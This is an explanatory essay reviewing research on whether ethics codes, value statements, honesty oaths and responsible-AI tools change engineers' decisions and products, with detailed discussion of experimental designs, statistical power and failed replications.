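# Do short ethics frameworks change what engineers ship?

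## What short ethics frameworks are and how one could change a product

A short ethics framework is a brief document meant to guide what people do at work: a code of conduct, a list of company values, a test question, a checklist or a form. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) dates one of the first textbooks on such codes to 1924 and cites a 2004 count in which just over half of the world's 200 largest companies had a code. Software companies adopted the practice, and since the late 2010s they and artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories have added their own templates and forms. The people who write these documents hope that engineers will build something differently because of them. It is hard to find out whether that happens, because a document can change a product only if many other things go right.

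### The devices

A code of conduct is a formal document of behavioural rules for the members of a company or profession. The best-known one in computing belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. ACM (2018) replaced its 1992 code with a text that runs from general principles, such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy, to the duties of leaders. Under the code, computing professionals who cannot reliably predict a system's future risks should keep reassessing those risks as people use the system, or else not deploy it. ACM can discipline a member who breaks the code, but it cannot stop the member's employer from shipping a product.

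A value statement is a list of what an organisation says it stands for, usually without rules or penalties. The AI company Anthropic lists seven values in *Making AI systems you can rely on*, including "Act for the global good" and "Do the simple thing that works". Each comes with a paragraph of explanation but no consequence for ignoring it. Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001 amid an accounting scandal, listed four values: respect, integrity, communication and excellence.

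A brief ethical test is even shorter, with one or a few questions to ask before acting. The most familiar is the newspaper test. Berkshire Hathaway's *Code of Business Conduct and Ethics* (2024) includes a version from Warren Buffett, the investor who built the company. Employees should ask whether they would be willing to see an act "appear the next day on the front page of their local paper", where their families and friends would read it. Every two years for more than 25 years, Buffett sent his managers a one-page memo on reputation that included the same test, according to Fortune (2025). He still expected some wrongdoing, and told the 2017 annual meeting, "As we sit here, somebody is doing something wrong at Berkshire" (Government Executive, 2017). Berkshire's code also provides an anonymous hotline and threatens dismissal, so nobody could credit good behaviour there to the question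 alone.

The reversibility test asks people to swap places with those they affect. Slides for computing students at the Colorado School of Mines phrase it as "would this choice still look good if I traded places?" Clarkson University's *Davis' Seven Step Guide for Ethical Decision Making* sets out a longer procedure by the philosopher Michael Davis that includes both tests, though he did not invent them. Davis puts the tests at step five, after the person has stated the problem, checked the facts and listed the options, so the tests are for someone who already suspects that something is wrong.

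Members of Rotary, the international service club, recite the Four-Way Test, a set of questions about any plan or statement: is it true, is it fair to everyone involved, will it create goodwill and friendship, and will it benefit everyone it affects? Herbert Taylor wrote the test in 1932 for Club Aluminum, a nearly bankrupt Chicago cookware company, because he thought his industry's code was too long for anyone to memorise. According to the Rotary speech *Four-Way Test and Vocational Service* (1956), Taylor tried the questions on himself for about sixty days, then had his department heads check the company's plans and advertising against them, and words like "best" and "finest" disappeared from the advertisements. If the story is accurate, a short text changed what a company put out, though the person who introduced it was the company's president. The sales recovery that usually ends the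 story is weaker evidence, because Taylor also moved the cookware into shops and offered free trials and payment plans, according to Engleman (2009) in Rotary's own magazine.

Responsible AI tools are templates, processes or programs meant to help developers find and reduce harms from an AI system. A model card is a short structured document on a trained model's uses, performance and limits. When researchers at Google proposed the format, one of their sample cards described a program that detects smiles in photographs and listed its error rates by the age and gender of the people pictured. A datasheet explains how a dataset's makers put it together, what it contains and what people should use it for. When AI labs release a model, they publish a system card, which is a longer report on safety and capabilities.

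An impact assessment is a structured account of whom a system may harm and what its owners will do about it, written before or during deployment. Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire of this kind for automated decision systems. The score places a system in one of four impact levels, and the level determines which safeguards the department must add. An assessment can also serve as a release gate if, beyond completing and filing the form, a named person or body must approve the product before it can pass a set point in development.

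### From the page to the product

For a framework to change a product through the person who reads it, six things have to happen in order:

1. Someone on the team reads it and has it in mind when the decision comes up.
2. That person recognises that the decision raises a problem.
3. They decide differently from how they would otherwise have decided.
4. They have the authority to act, or persuade someone who has.
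5. The release changes.
6. Less harm follows.

Suppose a team is building a weather app. The draft design records each phone's exact position every five minutes and keeps the records indefinitely. A local forecast requires only the town the user is in when they open the app.

One engineer on the team has read the ACM code, whose principle 1.6 limits collection to "the minimum amount of personal information necessary". But she read it two years ago, and the location log is one of a dozen items in an afternoon's design review. In a chapter on ethics tests for computing students, Frey and Cruz-Cruz observe that people make most ethical decisions out of habit while building something, without using any such test.

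If she does remember, whether she sees a problem depends on how she reads the word "necessary". The town is enough for a forecast, but if the product manager has promised advertisers a record of where users shop, exact positions are necessary for that purpose. ACM left this room for interpretation deliberately. During the revision, many commenters asked for firm definitions of terms such as "harm" and "public good". The task force declined, explaining in Communications of the ACM that social values are fluid and that professionals ought to keep up their own skill in ethical reflection. The adopted code includes a warning that it is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems". That choice is defensible, but it means two engineers can read the same sentence and arrive at opposite designs.

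She may also see the problem but leave the design alone because the deadline is on Friday. A brief test might help here, since she would not want a newspaper to print a map of her own movements. Suppose she then proposes storing only the town and deleting it after a day. If she would have proposed that without the code, the code has had no effect. The philosopher John Ladd argued more generally in 1985, in a passage that Kaptein and Schwartz quote, that those who most need a code will not follow it and that good people already know what they ought to do. This division is too neat, because a well-meaning engineer may never have thought of a location history as dangerous, and a sentence about minimum data could inform her. Still, his objection means a study has to rule out the possibility that engineers would have made the same choices without the code, so it needs a comparison with people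 who did not read it.

The engineer also needs authority, because her manager owns the database design. Some frameworks address this. Santa Clara University's ethics toolkit has adopting teams settle who will oversee each tool and how performance reviews will reward its use, and ACM's principle 3.4 calls on leaders to reward compliance. Staff comments in Enron's *Lay It on the Line* (2001), an employee survey from three months before the bankruptcy, describe a company whose leaders rewarded something else. One employee complained of treatment that ran counter to the values displayed in the lobby. Another wrote that the company promoted people for the risks they took and the money they made. A third recalled a time when the group responsible for controlling risk could not turn down a deal. These comments come from unhappy people in a company already in trouble, and some of their colleagues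 named managers who did live by the values. The complaints describe decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a formal policy while its daily work goes on unchanged.

Even if the manager agrees, an advertising library inside the app may keep sending exact coordinates, or a later update may bring back the old log for a new feature. If the release does change, a thief who breaks into the company's servers will find less to steal. But users are better off only if their data would otherwise have been leaked or misused, and if no other app on the same phone is already selling their movements.

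The page reduces harm only if all six steps happen, so their probabilities multiply. If each step has, for illustration, a 70 per cent chance of happening once the one before it has happened, the chance that the page reduces harm is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. Making the code so memorable that everyone has it in mind would raise this only to 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. If the team has no say over the design, the authority step has no chance of happening, and better wording will not help.

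Not every device has to go through every step to change a product. Taylor's path was short because he was the reader, the decision-maker and the boss. A release gate works mainly by giving somebody the authority to refuse a release. A published model card may work through a customer or a journalist who never meets the engineer.

### How near the evidence comes

Researchers have studied these frameworks at very different distances from a finished product.

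Opinion surveys are the least direct evidence of whether a framework changed a product. Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed 79 empirical studies of business codes and found that 61 per cent relied on people's perceptions. In one, a researcher asked 490 Canadian corporations whether their code affected profits; 100 answered, and 68 of those thought the effect was positive. Those answers show what companies believe about codes they have paid for. Asking people what they have done differently is somewhat better. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers showed AI practitioners stories about possible harms from their own systems and later followed up. Some reported stricter labelling standards or new safety checks on training data, and one admitted changing nothing. These changes concern real work, but the only evidence for them is what the participants said.

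In a vignette study, people say what they would do in a described situation. In a Norwegian study summarised by Kaptein and Schwartz, Marnburg gave hypothetical dilemmas to employees of companies with and without codes and found no difference between the two groups' answers. Vignettes suit experiments because a researcher can randomly assign who reads a code first, as in the best-known experiment on the ACM code. Vignettes cover the third step on the list, but only hypothetically, since participants face no manager or Friday deadline and lose nothing by giving a good answer.

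Some experiments use games in which players can earn more money by lying. A participant might roll a die in private and be paid more for reporting a higher number, while the researcher compares the reports with the results expected by chance. These games measure behavior, whereas a vignette yields only a prediction of it. But the sums are small, and players don't need anyone's permission to act, so the games don't test the effect of authority.

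Records of real conduct reflect whether people had the authority to act, because they show what people did when colleagues and managers could obstruct them. These records include expense claims, disciplinary findings and, for the weather team, the design documents from before and after the company adopted a privacy checklist. Release records, which show what a company shipped, altered, delayed or withdrew, are closest to the product. Anyone with the right software can also check the weather app's network traffic to see whether it sends exact coordinates.

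Evidence close to the product often can't show whether a framework changed it. Careful companies may both adopt checklists and ship careful products, so their release records would look good even if the checklists contributed nothing. A randomised vignette study can show that reading a framework changed people's answers, but not that it changed anything else. The ideal study would randomly assign teams to use a framework and then examine what they released. Little of the research resembles this. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practice, and only two used controlled experiments.

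### Usable or effective

Makers of responsible AI tools do evaluate them, but mostly not for their effect on products. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) analysed 37 publications on 27 tools, chosen for variety from an initial list of 243. Ten of the 27 were software toolkits, six were documentation formats and five were workshop guides. All three researchers worked in industry research and had experience of building such tools.

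They distinguish usability, which is how easily people can use a tool, from effectiveness, which is whether using it causes the intended change. Most of the evaluations were small qualitative studies of usability. Typically, a practitioner or student worked through a task alone with the tool, often on a public dataset such as US census records from 1994. Only four of the 37 publications discussed effectiveness directly. Two reported early tests of workshop guides, one in a classroom and one over a series of pilot workshops, neither close to a release. A third claimed societal impact, and the fourth pointed out that user-focused measures capture only part of what makes a project succeed.

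Berman and colleagues' running example is a form for documenting datasets, much like a datasheet. A usability study would show whether data scientists can fill it in easily. The people who design such forms also want, among other things, fewer cases in which somebody trains a model on unsuitable data. Berman and colleagues write out how the form is meant to achieve this. If the dataset's creators record its relevant characteristics, and practitioners read that record before choosing a dataset, then practitioners will train models only on suitable data.

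Each of these conditions can fail independently. The creators may lack the expertise to know which characteristics matter. A practitioner may read that a dataset is unsuitable and use it anyway because no other is available. To test effectiveness, a researcher would have to check each condition and then whether misuse fell. The researcher could randomly assign some participants to use the form on a laboratory task, which would isolate the form's effect, but in an artificial setting. The researcher could instead follow teams at several companies over a long period, which would capture real work but leave many other possible explanations for the results.

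Usability is a poor measure of effectiveness, and sometimes a misleading one, although a form that nobody can complete will not change anything. Many of the tools are meant to interrupt the usual way of working, yet evaluators tend to judge them by how smoothly they fit into it. Testing people individually also leaves out the step where the weather engineer was most likely to get stuck. Berman and colleagues note that a practitioner may find a documentation form easy in a study and then fail to get a manager's support for spending time on it.

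The figure of four in 37 can't be taken as an estimate for the whole field, because the sample was small and chosen for breadth, the search ended in 2022, and companies may hold unpublished internal evaluations. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 226 tools and found that only 36.3 per cent came with any sign that their creators had checked usability or effectiveness. Even a hypothetical case study counted as a check, so the share of tools tested for an effect on a real product is presumably much smaller.

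## Does reading a code change a decision?

The simplest way for a code to change a product is for an engineer to read it and decide differently. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in a vignette experiment with the ACM code and found no effect. The experiment was too small to prove that codes do not work, though some later writers have cited it as proof.

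### The ACM experiment

In *Can corporate codes of ethics influence behavior?*, Cleek and Leonard (1998) gave 150 business students seven scenarios and concluded that corporate codes did not influence their decisions. McNamara and colleagues used this design with software engineers, so they needed dilemmas that programmers really face. In pilot interviews, they found that people might not remember ethical decisions from their own work or want to discuss them face to face. They instead sorted 82 posts about ethics from Software Engineering Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site for programmers, into six topics, including user data collection, code quality and honesty to customers.

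They drew up 21 vignettes from these posts and the business-student scenarios, tried them on nine graduate students and kept 11. They favoured vignettes on which the nine had disagreed, because they thought nobody needs a code to settle an easy question. Two of the 11 resemble well-known scandals. In one, the developer can download data to a personal hard drive and continue working at home, or stay longer at work. This recalls the engineer who took self-driving car code home from Waymo and then left to work for its competitor Uber. In the other, the developer can write software that evades a test, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to keep pollution within the legal limit only when they detected an inspection.

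The participants were 63 undergraduates from a software engineering course, who earned extra credit, and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience, recruited by a survey company. Everyone read that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random (29 students and 49 professionals), also read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code. They saw a brief version of the code and could open the full text in another tab. The other 34 students and 56 professionals read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then answered the vignettes in random order, choosing one of two actions or "unsure".

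On none of the 11 vignettes did the answers of the two groups differ significantly, among students or among professionals. In the Waymo vignette, 5 of the 49 professionals who saw the code chose to take the data home, as did 6 of the 56 who did not. These are the counts for five of the vignettes:

| Vignette and answer | Professionals with the code | Professionals without it | Students with the code | Students without it |
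|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: take the data home | 5 of 49 | 6 of 56 | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 |
| Volkswagen: write the test-evading software | 21 of 49 | 21 of 56 | 5 of 29 | 7 of 34 |
| User data collection: answer A | 15 of 49 | 22 of 56 | 8 of 29 | 15 of 34 |
| Responsibility to report: answer A | 35 of 49 | 33 of 56 | 23 of 29 | 23 of 34 |
| Intellectual property: answer A | 35 of 49 | 28 of 56 | 13 of 29 | 16 of 34 |

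About 40 per cent of the professionals said they would write the test-evading software, whether or not they had read the ethics code. Yet 100 of the 105 said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

McNamara and colleagues could check whether the students had skipped the text, because they had logged visits to the web page. Only two students in the code group had neither opened the full code nor stayed on the company description for thirty seconds, and excluding them did not change the result. The researchers did not track the professionals this way, so some of the 49 may have skimmed the text.

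The comparison group matters more, because those participants had also just read that their new employer cared about ethics. The experiment therefore compares the ACM code with a sentence about ethics, rather than with no mention of ethics. If such a sentence makes people more careful, it would have done so in both groups. Some of the comparison group may also have had the code in mind, since 39 of the 105 professionals already knew that the ACM had one. Both effects would shrink any difference between the groups. But the set-up also favoured the code, because participants saw the text only minutes before deciding.

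The vignettes were also chosen to be hard. If nine graduate students disagreed about a case, the code may not settle it either, especially since its drafters deliberately left words like "harm" open. A developer could take the code seriously and still find no answer in it about whether to work late or take the data home.

### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

A study of this size can easily miss a real effect. Suppose that half of all developers would choose a certain answer without reading the code, and that a researcher compares two groups of 50.

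Even if the code does nothing, the two groups will rarely match exactly, because each is a random handful of people. The standard error, which measures the typical size of such a chance gap, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

Researchers conventionally call a gap significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large no more than 5 per cent of the time. To meet that threshold here, the gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 20 points.

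Suppose the code really does shift 20 per cent of developers. Chance will put the observed gap below 20 points about half the time, and the researcher will then miss this large effect. For the usual target of an 80 per cent chance of finding the effect, the true shift must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or (1.96 + 0.84) × 10 = 28 points. A fuller formula, which accounts for percentages varying less as they move away from one half, gives about 27.

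A code that changed the minds of one in ten developers would be worth having, since showing people a page takes almost no effort. With 50 people per group, a researcher would detect that effect only about one time in six. Detecting it reliably would take nearly 390 people per group. The student groups had fewer than 50 people, and the smallest detectable difference for them was about 33 percentage points.

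These figures are for a single vignette. Running 11 tests at the 5 per cent level gives a 43 per cent chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent, so McNamara and colleagues applied a standard correction that sets a stricter threshold for significance. If the code affected only one vignette, the correction would raise the smallest detectable difference for the professionals from about 27 points to about 34.

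In the intellectual property vignette, 71 per cent of professionals with the code chose answer A, against 50 per cent of those without it. On a simple comparison of percentages, that 21-point gap has a p-value of about .025, which would pass the usual threshold if it were the only gap tested. It was the largest of 11, however, and does not pass once all 11 are taken into account. The gap was probably chance, since the students' answers differed by only two points, in the opposite direction, but the professionals' answers alone can't distinguish chance from a real effect of that size.

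In the Waymo vignette, the code could have reduced the behaviour only slightly, because few people chose to take the data home even without it (6 of 56). If none of the 49 professionals with the code had done so, the difference would still not have been significant after the correction. The observed counts are compatible with a true effect of roughly 12 percentage points in either direction, and a fall of 12 points would have eliminated the behaviour.

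Gan (2025) explains in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* that when a test finds no difference, there may be no effect or the sample may be too small, and the statistics alone cannot show which. Gan also warns against calculating a study's power from its own result, because this only restates the p-value. The 27-point figure does not have this problem because it depends on the number of people and an assumed base rate, not on the participants' answers.

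McNamara and colleagues could have detected a smaller effect with the same participants. They tested each vignette separately, though every participant had answered all 11. If they had marked each answer as closer to or further from the code and compared average scores, much of the chance variation would have cancelled out. If a person's answers to different vignettes were unrelated, the standard error would fall by a factor of √11, and a consistent shift of about 8 points would be detectable. Answers are probably somewhat related, so the smallest detectable shift would be larger. Somebody would also have to decide which answer the code favours, which is not always obvious.

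The experiment makes a very large effect unlikely. If briefly reading the code changed what a third of developers decided in dilemmas like these, at least one of the 11 comparisons would probably have been statistically significant. The experiment provides little evidence about whether reading the code changes one decision in ten or none.

McNamara and colleagues wrote that they had found no evidence of an influence and that more participants might produce significant results. They also cited six studies in other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two, including Cleek and Leonard's, that found no significant effect. Others described the result less cautiously. The team's university titled its press release *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, although the co-author it quoted said only that "we were unable to find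 any effect". *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) restated the finding as the claim that the effectiveness of codes "is almost zero". *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses it to support the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions.

### The students who remembered Volkswagen

The same experiment produced one positive result, which was unrelated to the code. After the vignettes, participants could mention any news stories they had recognised. Nobody mentioned the Waymo dispute, but 19 of the 63 students mentioned Volkswagen. None of those 19 had said they would write the test-evading software, whereas 12 of the other 44 had (p = .013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that helping developers connect their own decisions with notorious cases may be one way to influence them.

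The idea is plausible because a story, unlike an abstract principle, describes a recognisable situation and shows what happened next. But students were not randomly assigned to know the story. Those who follow news about corporate fraud may already care more about honesty and would have refused anyway. Anandayuvaraj (2022), who reviewed the paper for a site that summarises software research, called the sample behind this finding "very small".

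Whether students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal is also a poor measure of whether they knew about it. Many of the 105 professionals must have heard of it, because it had been international news since 2015 and most of them were over 40, but only one mentioned it. The people who mentioned it were probably those who read the vignette closely and took the time to comment, and they may also have answered more carefully.

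Even if the story did change minds, students may have learned more about risk than about ethics, since Volkswagen got caught and paid some $30 billion. They would also have learned about only one kind of software. A student who refuses to write an emissions cheat because of Volkswagen may have no similar story to recall when a product manager asks for more location data. A better test would give a news story to a random half of the participants and include some vignettes that do not resemble it.

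### Developers and their software since 2018

Nobody appears to have repeated the ACM experiment with developers. The nearest later work, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), tested a different kind of short text. The researchers had about 400 machine-learning engineers write real programs and examined what the programs did, which is a better measure than stated intentions.

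Most of the engineers were on a university training course, where the task was a graded assignment, and 60 were freelancers. Each had to write a program that predicted people's mathematical ability from biographical details like those on a job application, then apply it to 20,000 new people whose true scores the researchers knew. Cowgill and colleagues randomly gave some engineers representative training data and the rest unrepresentative data. Among those with unrepresentative data, one group also received a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased, and another received the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for such data.

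The reminder made the programs more accurate, mainly by reducing the scatter in their predictions rather than the systematic errors it warned about. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most who received it did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. Bias came mostly from the training data.

So a few sentences can change what engineers build, which vignettes could not show. But the conditions were favourable, because the engineers had strong incentives to predict well and a warning about errors in the data helps with that. Following the ACM code often means giving up money or time, for example by collecting less data than an advertiser would pay for. Engineers who welcome a warning that helps them predict well may still ignore requirements like that.

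AI coding agents, programs that write and change software with varying degrees of supervision, now read such texts too. Developers give them standing instructions in configuration files, which the agents read before they work. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) examined 40,079 of these files from 8,893 public software projects. They used AI models to sort the text and people to check the sorting, and found statements matching one of Australia's eight AI ethics principles in 39.4 per cent of the files and 61.5 per cent of the projects.

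These statements are more concrete than a professional code. Accountability usually becomes a rule that the agent must get a human's approval, and transparency becomes an instruction to report honestly on its work. Gao and colleagues counted any instruction whose content matched a principle, regardless of why it was written, so the total includes some ordinary good engineering. Most of the statements concern developers and project maintainers. Few mention the software's users, and society and the environment rarely appear.

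According to Gao and colleagues, no one has tested whether the agents obey ethical instructions. Testing this should be easier with agents than with people. A researcher could give an agent the same task several hundred times with an ethical instruction and several hundred times without it, then inspect the code. This would avoid the shortage of participants that limited the ACM experiment and measure the software itself rather than an intention, but the results would apply only to agents.

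### A bribery policy at a technology company

The strongest workplace test of whether reading a code changes decisions comes from outside software ethics. In *Is Less More?*, Koebis, Oded and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 1,235 employees of an international technology company that was about to introduce an anti-bribery policy. They randomly assigned the employees to read the full policy (19 pages in legal language), a two-page version, a single illustrated page with the essential rules, or nothing. All four groups then answered questions about the rules and about what behaviour they considered normal, and played a bribery game for real money.

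None of the three documents improved employees' knowledge of the rules or reduced bribery in the game, compared with reading nothing. The short versions did no better than the long one. This counts against the view that codes fail because they are too long, which Herbert Taylor held when he wrote the Four-Way Test. However, Taylor's managers used his questions repeatedly on their own advertisements, while these employees read a document once.

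This null result deserves more weight than the one from the ACM experiment because the participants were real employees reading their own employer's policy, they stood to lose something by their choices in the game, and each group had about 309 people. For a yes-or-no outcome with a base rate of one half, the calculation above gives a detectable difference of about 11 points between any two groups, or about 9 points if all three policy groups are compared with the group that read nothing. The study could still have missed smaller effects.

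People who had just read the policy knew no more about it than people who had not. *Study: Maybe Compliance Policies Don't Matter*, a post on the compliance blog Radical Compliance about an earlier draft of the study, suggests one reason. A typical question described four situations and asked which did not raise a red flag under the policy. Anyone with a general sense of what bribery looks like has a good chance of answering that correctly. The company had also issued a new code of conduct a few months before it prepared the policy, so employees who were given no document may already have seen similar rules.

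If so, the experiment supports part of John Ladd's objection, that decent people already know what a code contains. It is weaker evidence about rules that nobody could guess, such as the maximum value of a gift or whom to call before accepting one, which a short document might well teach. Much of the ACM code seems guessable, since few developers need to be told to avoid harm, though its rule on minimum data may be an exception.

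Employees' beliefs about other people predicted their conduct in the game. Those who thought bribery was normal were more likely to bribe, whichever document they had read. According to Radical Compliance, employees who more firmly regarded bribery as wrong also did better on questions about the policy. They seem to have answered from their sense of what is acceptable rather than from the document.

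Koebis and colleagues did not assign these beliefs at random, so they may not be the cause. A person inclined to pay a bribe has a reason to believe that everybody does it. But if the beliefs do drive conduct, a policy document is a weak way to change them, because employees have much better evidence about what is normal. They see which colleagues win contracts, how they win them, and whom the company promotes afterwards. The experiment could not add to that evidence. Employees read a text but did not swear an honesty oath, and no manager would discipline them for a bribe in a game.

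## Pledges, reminders and one-question tests at the moment of choice

Many organisations ask people to promise good conduct as well as read about it. Dutch bankers swear an oath, some business graduates take one, and tax forms usually include a declaration to sign. Other organisations show people a reminder or a single question just before they act. The best-known early evidence for such prompts failed to replicate. A much larger experiment has since found that some oaths modestly reduce lying in a game with very low stakes.

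### Why a prompt might work

The usual explanation is self-concept maintenance theory, which holds that people want to gain from cheating but also want to keep thinking of themselves as honest, so they cheat only as much as they can excuse. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with private die-rolling games, in which the average reported roll was 3.63. Honest reports of a fair die would average 3.50, and the average would be 6 if everyone lied as much as possible.

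If the theory is right, a prompt can work in two ways. A reminder brings a rule to mind when someone would rather not think about it, which makes their excuse harder to sustain. A promise makes lying feel worse, because the liar also breaks their word. Both require the person to know already that the act is wrong, which may be a reasonable assumption for bribery but is less reasonable for a design decision whose harm nobody has noticed.

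### Two famous results that did not hold up

In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely gave 229 people a set of grids and asked them to find the two numbers in each that added up to 10. Two participants, picked at random, would receive $10 for every grid they reported solving. Before the task, some people spent two minutes writing down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, while the others listed books they had read in high school. After the task, half the participants tore out the puzzle page and kept it, so they could exaggerate their score.

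Among people who could cheat, those who had listed books reported solving an average of 4.22 grids, compared with 2.77 for those who had listed Commandments. When the researchers could check the page, which list people had written made no difference (3.06 and 3.12). The religious reminder seemed to have eliminated cheating. Other researchers cited the article more than 1,600 times in ten years, and a set of policy recommendations to President Obama drew on the experiment.

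Verschuere and colleagues then had 25 laboratories repeat the experiment with 5,786 participants, following a protocol that Mazar, Amir and Ariely had approved. In the main analysis, which covered 19 of the laboratories, people who could cheat reported an average of 0.11 more grids after recalling the Commandments than after recalling books. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. Even a reduction of 0.09 grids would be about a sixteenth of the original effect.

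The Commandments are a very general reminder, and most have nothing to do with puzzles, so a reminder closer to the job might work better. Ferdiansah, Chong and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Ethical Commitment Reminder and Reciprocity in the Workplace*, gave 124 managers in American manufacturing a scenario about a manager who owes a subordinate a favour and can repay it by misreporting. The managers were less willing to misreport when the scenario included a yearly online test on the company's code of ethics, but this was only a vignette study.

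The other famous result concerned where people sign a form. They normally sign at the bottom, after filling it in. In 2012 five researchers, including Mazar, Ariely and Francesca Gino, reported that people lied less if they signed at the top, before they began. The evidence came from two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment in which 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their odometer readings. Governments around the world spent time and effort applying the idea.

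In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020) ran six experiments with 5,794 people and did not find that signing first reduced dishonesty. The team included all five researchers from the original 2012 study. Their last experiment repeated the first one from that study, with 1,235 participants. Depending on the measure, its results were 7.7 to 12.5 times more probable if signing first had no effect than under the alternative they tested.

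Kristal and colleagues also re-examined the insurance data. Customers who signed at the top had reported driving 2,428 more miles than those who signed at the bottom. This seemed to show greater honesty, since understating mileage can make insurance cheaper. But the two groups' odometer readings had differed by 15,342 miles before the experiment began, more than six times the supposed effect. With so many customers, random assignment would rarely leave a gap of even 2,000 miles. The journal retracted the 2012 paper on 13 September 2021, according to a note by Mazar (2023).

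So moving the signature box is not a useful intervention. Declarations may still be useful, because Kristal and colleagues compared two places to sign and made no claim about whether signing an honesty statement is better than signing nothing.

### Twenty-one oaths

In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2025), Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues studied that question with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Their longer preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), lists the wording and results of every oath. Mazar and Ariely were among the co-authors, but the team registered its analysis in advance and put the data online, so the earlier failures give little reason to discount this study.

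Participants sorted odd and even numbers in four rounds of up to 30 seconds and earned a penny for every second left over. They then reported their earnings and paid 35 per cent of the reported amount as tax, which went to the Red Cross. Average earnings were 49p, so a typical participant could gain at most 17p by reporting nothing, and there was no penalty for lying.

One group saw no oath. Everyone else saw one of 21 and committed to it by ticking a box or retyping the text, though they could also go on without doing either. With no oath, people declared 82.3 per cent of their income on average. Across all the oaths the figure was 86.2 per cent. Ten of the 21 produced a statistically significant improvement after correction for the number of tests, with gains of 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. These are some of the results:

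| Content of the oath | Income declared | People who under-reported | Significantly better than no oath |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% | – |
| Plain promise to give honest information in this study | 85.0% | 27.5% | No |
| Promise to be honest when reporting income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% | Yes |
| Plain promise, plus "misreporting is forbidden" | 89.4% | 21.5% | Yes |
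| Plain promise, plus: lying takes money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 22.2% | Yes |
| Plain promise, plus: honesty brings the Red Cross more money | 85.6% | 25.8% | No |
| Plain promise, plus: most people think honest reporting is right | 87.0% | 24.3% | Yes |
| Plain promise, plus "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% | No |
| Plain promise, sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% | No |
| Plain promise, plus: to earn the trust of fellow citizens | 82.7% | 28.8% | No |

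The two oaths that worked best left the least room for interpretation, because one named the exact act and the other stated the rule. Swearing on one's honour made the promise more solemn but no clearer, and it worked no better than the plain version. Shaul Shalvi, a behavioural economist who wrote a commentary on the study, concluded that "it's good to be clear" in Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*.

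The ranking isn't settled, though. None of the 20 other oaths reliably beat the plain promise once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Zickfeld and colleagues also note that they did not test the same sentences without a promise attached. Someone who swears the oath about forbidden misreporting has learned a rule that the people with no oath never saw, and the rule alone may have produced the effect.

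Hardly anyone could reliably predict which wordings would work. The project's researchers had proposed 98 ideas and voted on which to test. When 34 of them forecast the results, their predictions had a correlation of 0.07 with the outcomes, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Outside behavioural scientists, laypeople, finance and insurance workers, and three AI language models all scored between 0.16 and 0.18, but with only 21 oaths, those scores can't be distinguished from guessing either. The scientists were better at judging the size of the effects, with an average error of about 4 points against almost 9 for laypeople. A company that drafts its own pledge has no better way to know whether the wording is good unless it tests several and measures the results.

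Retyping the oath worked slightly better on average than ticking a box, but the difference was not significant. For the oath that named the exact act, the difference was large, with a gain of 12.6 points among people who retyped it and 5.0 among those who ticked a box. Many employees also tick a box each year to confirm that they have read their company's code of conduct.

Earlier research also points to small effects. A meta-analysis of 124 results, which Zickfeld and colleagues summarise, put the average effect of oaths, pledges and honour codes at 0.27 standard deviations, or as little as 0.14 after correcting for unpublished failures. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a separate series of experiments in which the average effect was 0.13, and in one of them the oath increased dishonesty.

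### Pledges and codes in paid work

Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, tested a pledge on workers they hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers made market research calls, with a bonus for every survey response. They had no reason to think anyone could check their reports, but the researchers owned the phone numbers and could see which calls came in.

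Workers who had to sign an honour code misreported 0.54 fewer calls out of five on average, but they were no less likely to claim bonuses they had not earned. Perhaps a pledge can stop people from hiding a skipped task but is too weak when lying brings in extra money. There may also have been few false bonus claims for a pledge to reduce.

Some workers also read about their employer's good works. This reduced misreporting by 0.65 calls, about as much as the pledge did, and the pledge added little for workers who had read it. Burbano and Chiles had surveyed about 200 full-time employees on a similar scenario and concluded that both treatments work by making people feel worse about lying to their employer. If so, the same pledge should reduce misreporting less at a company where staff think badly of their employer, as some did at Enron.

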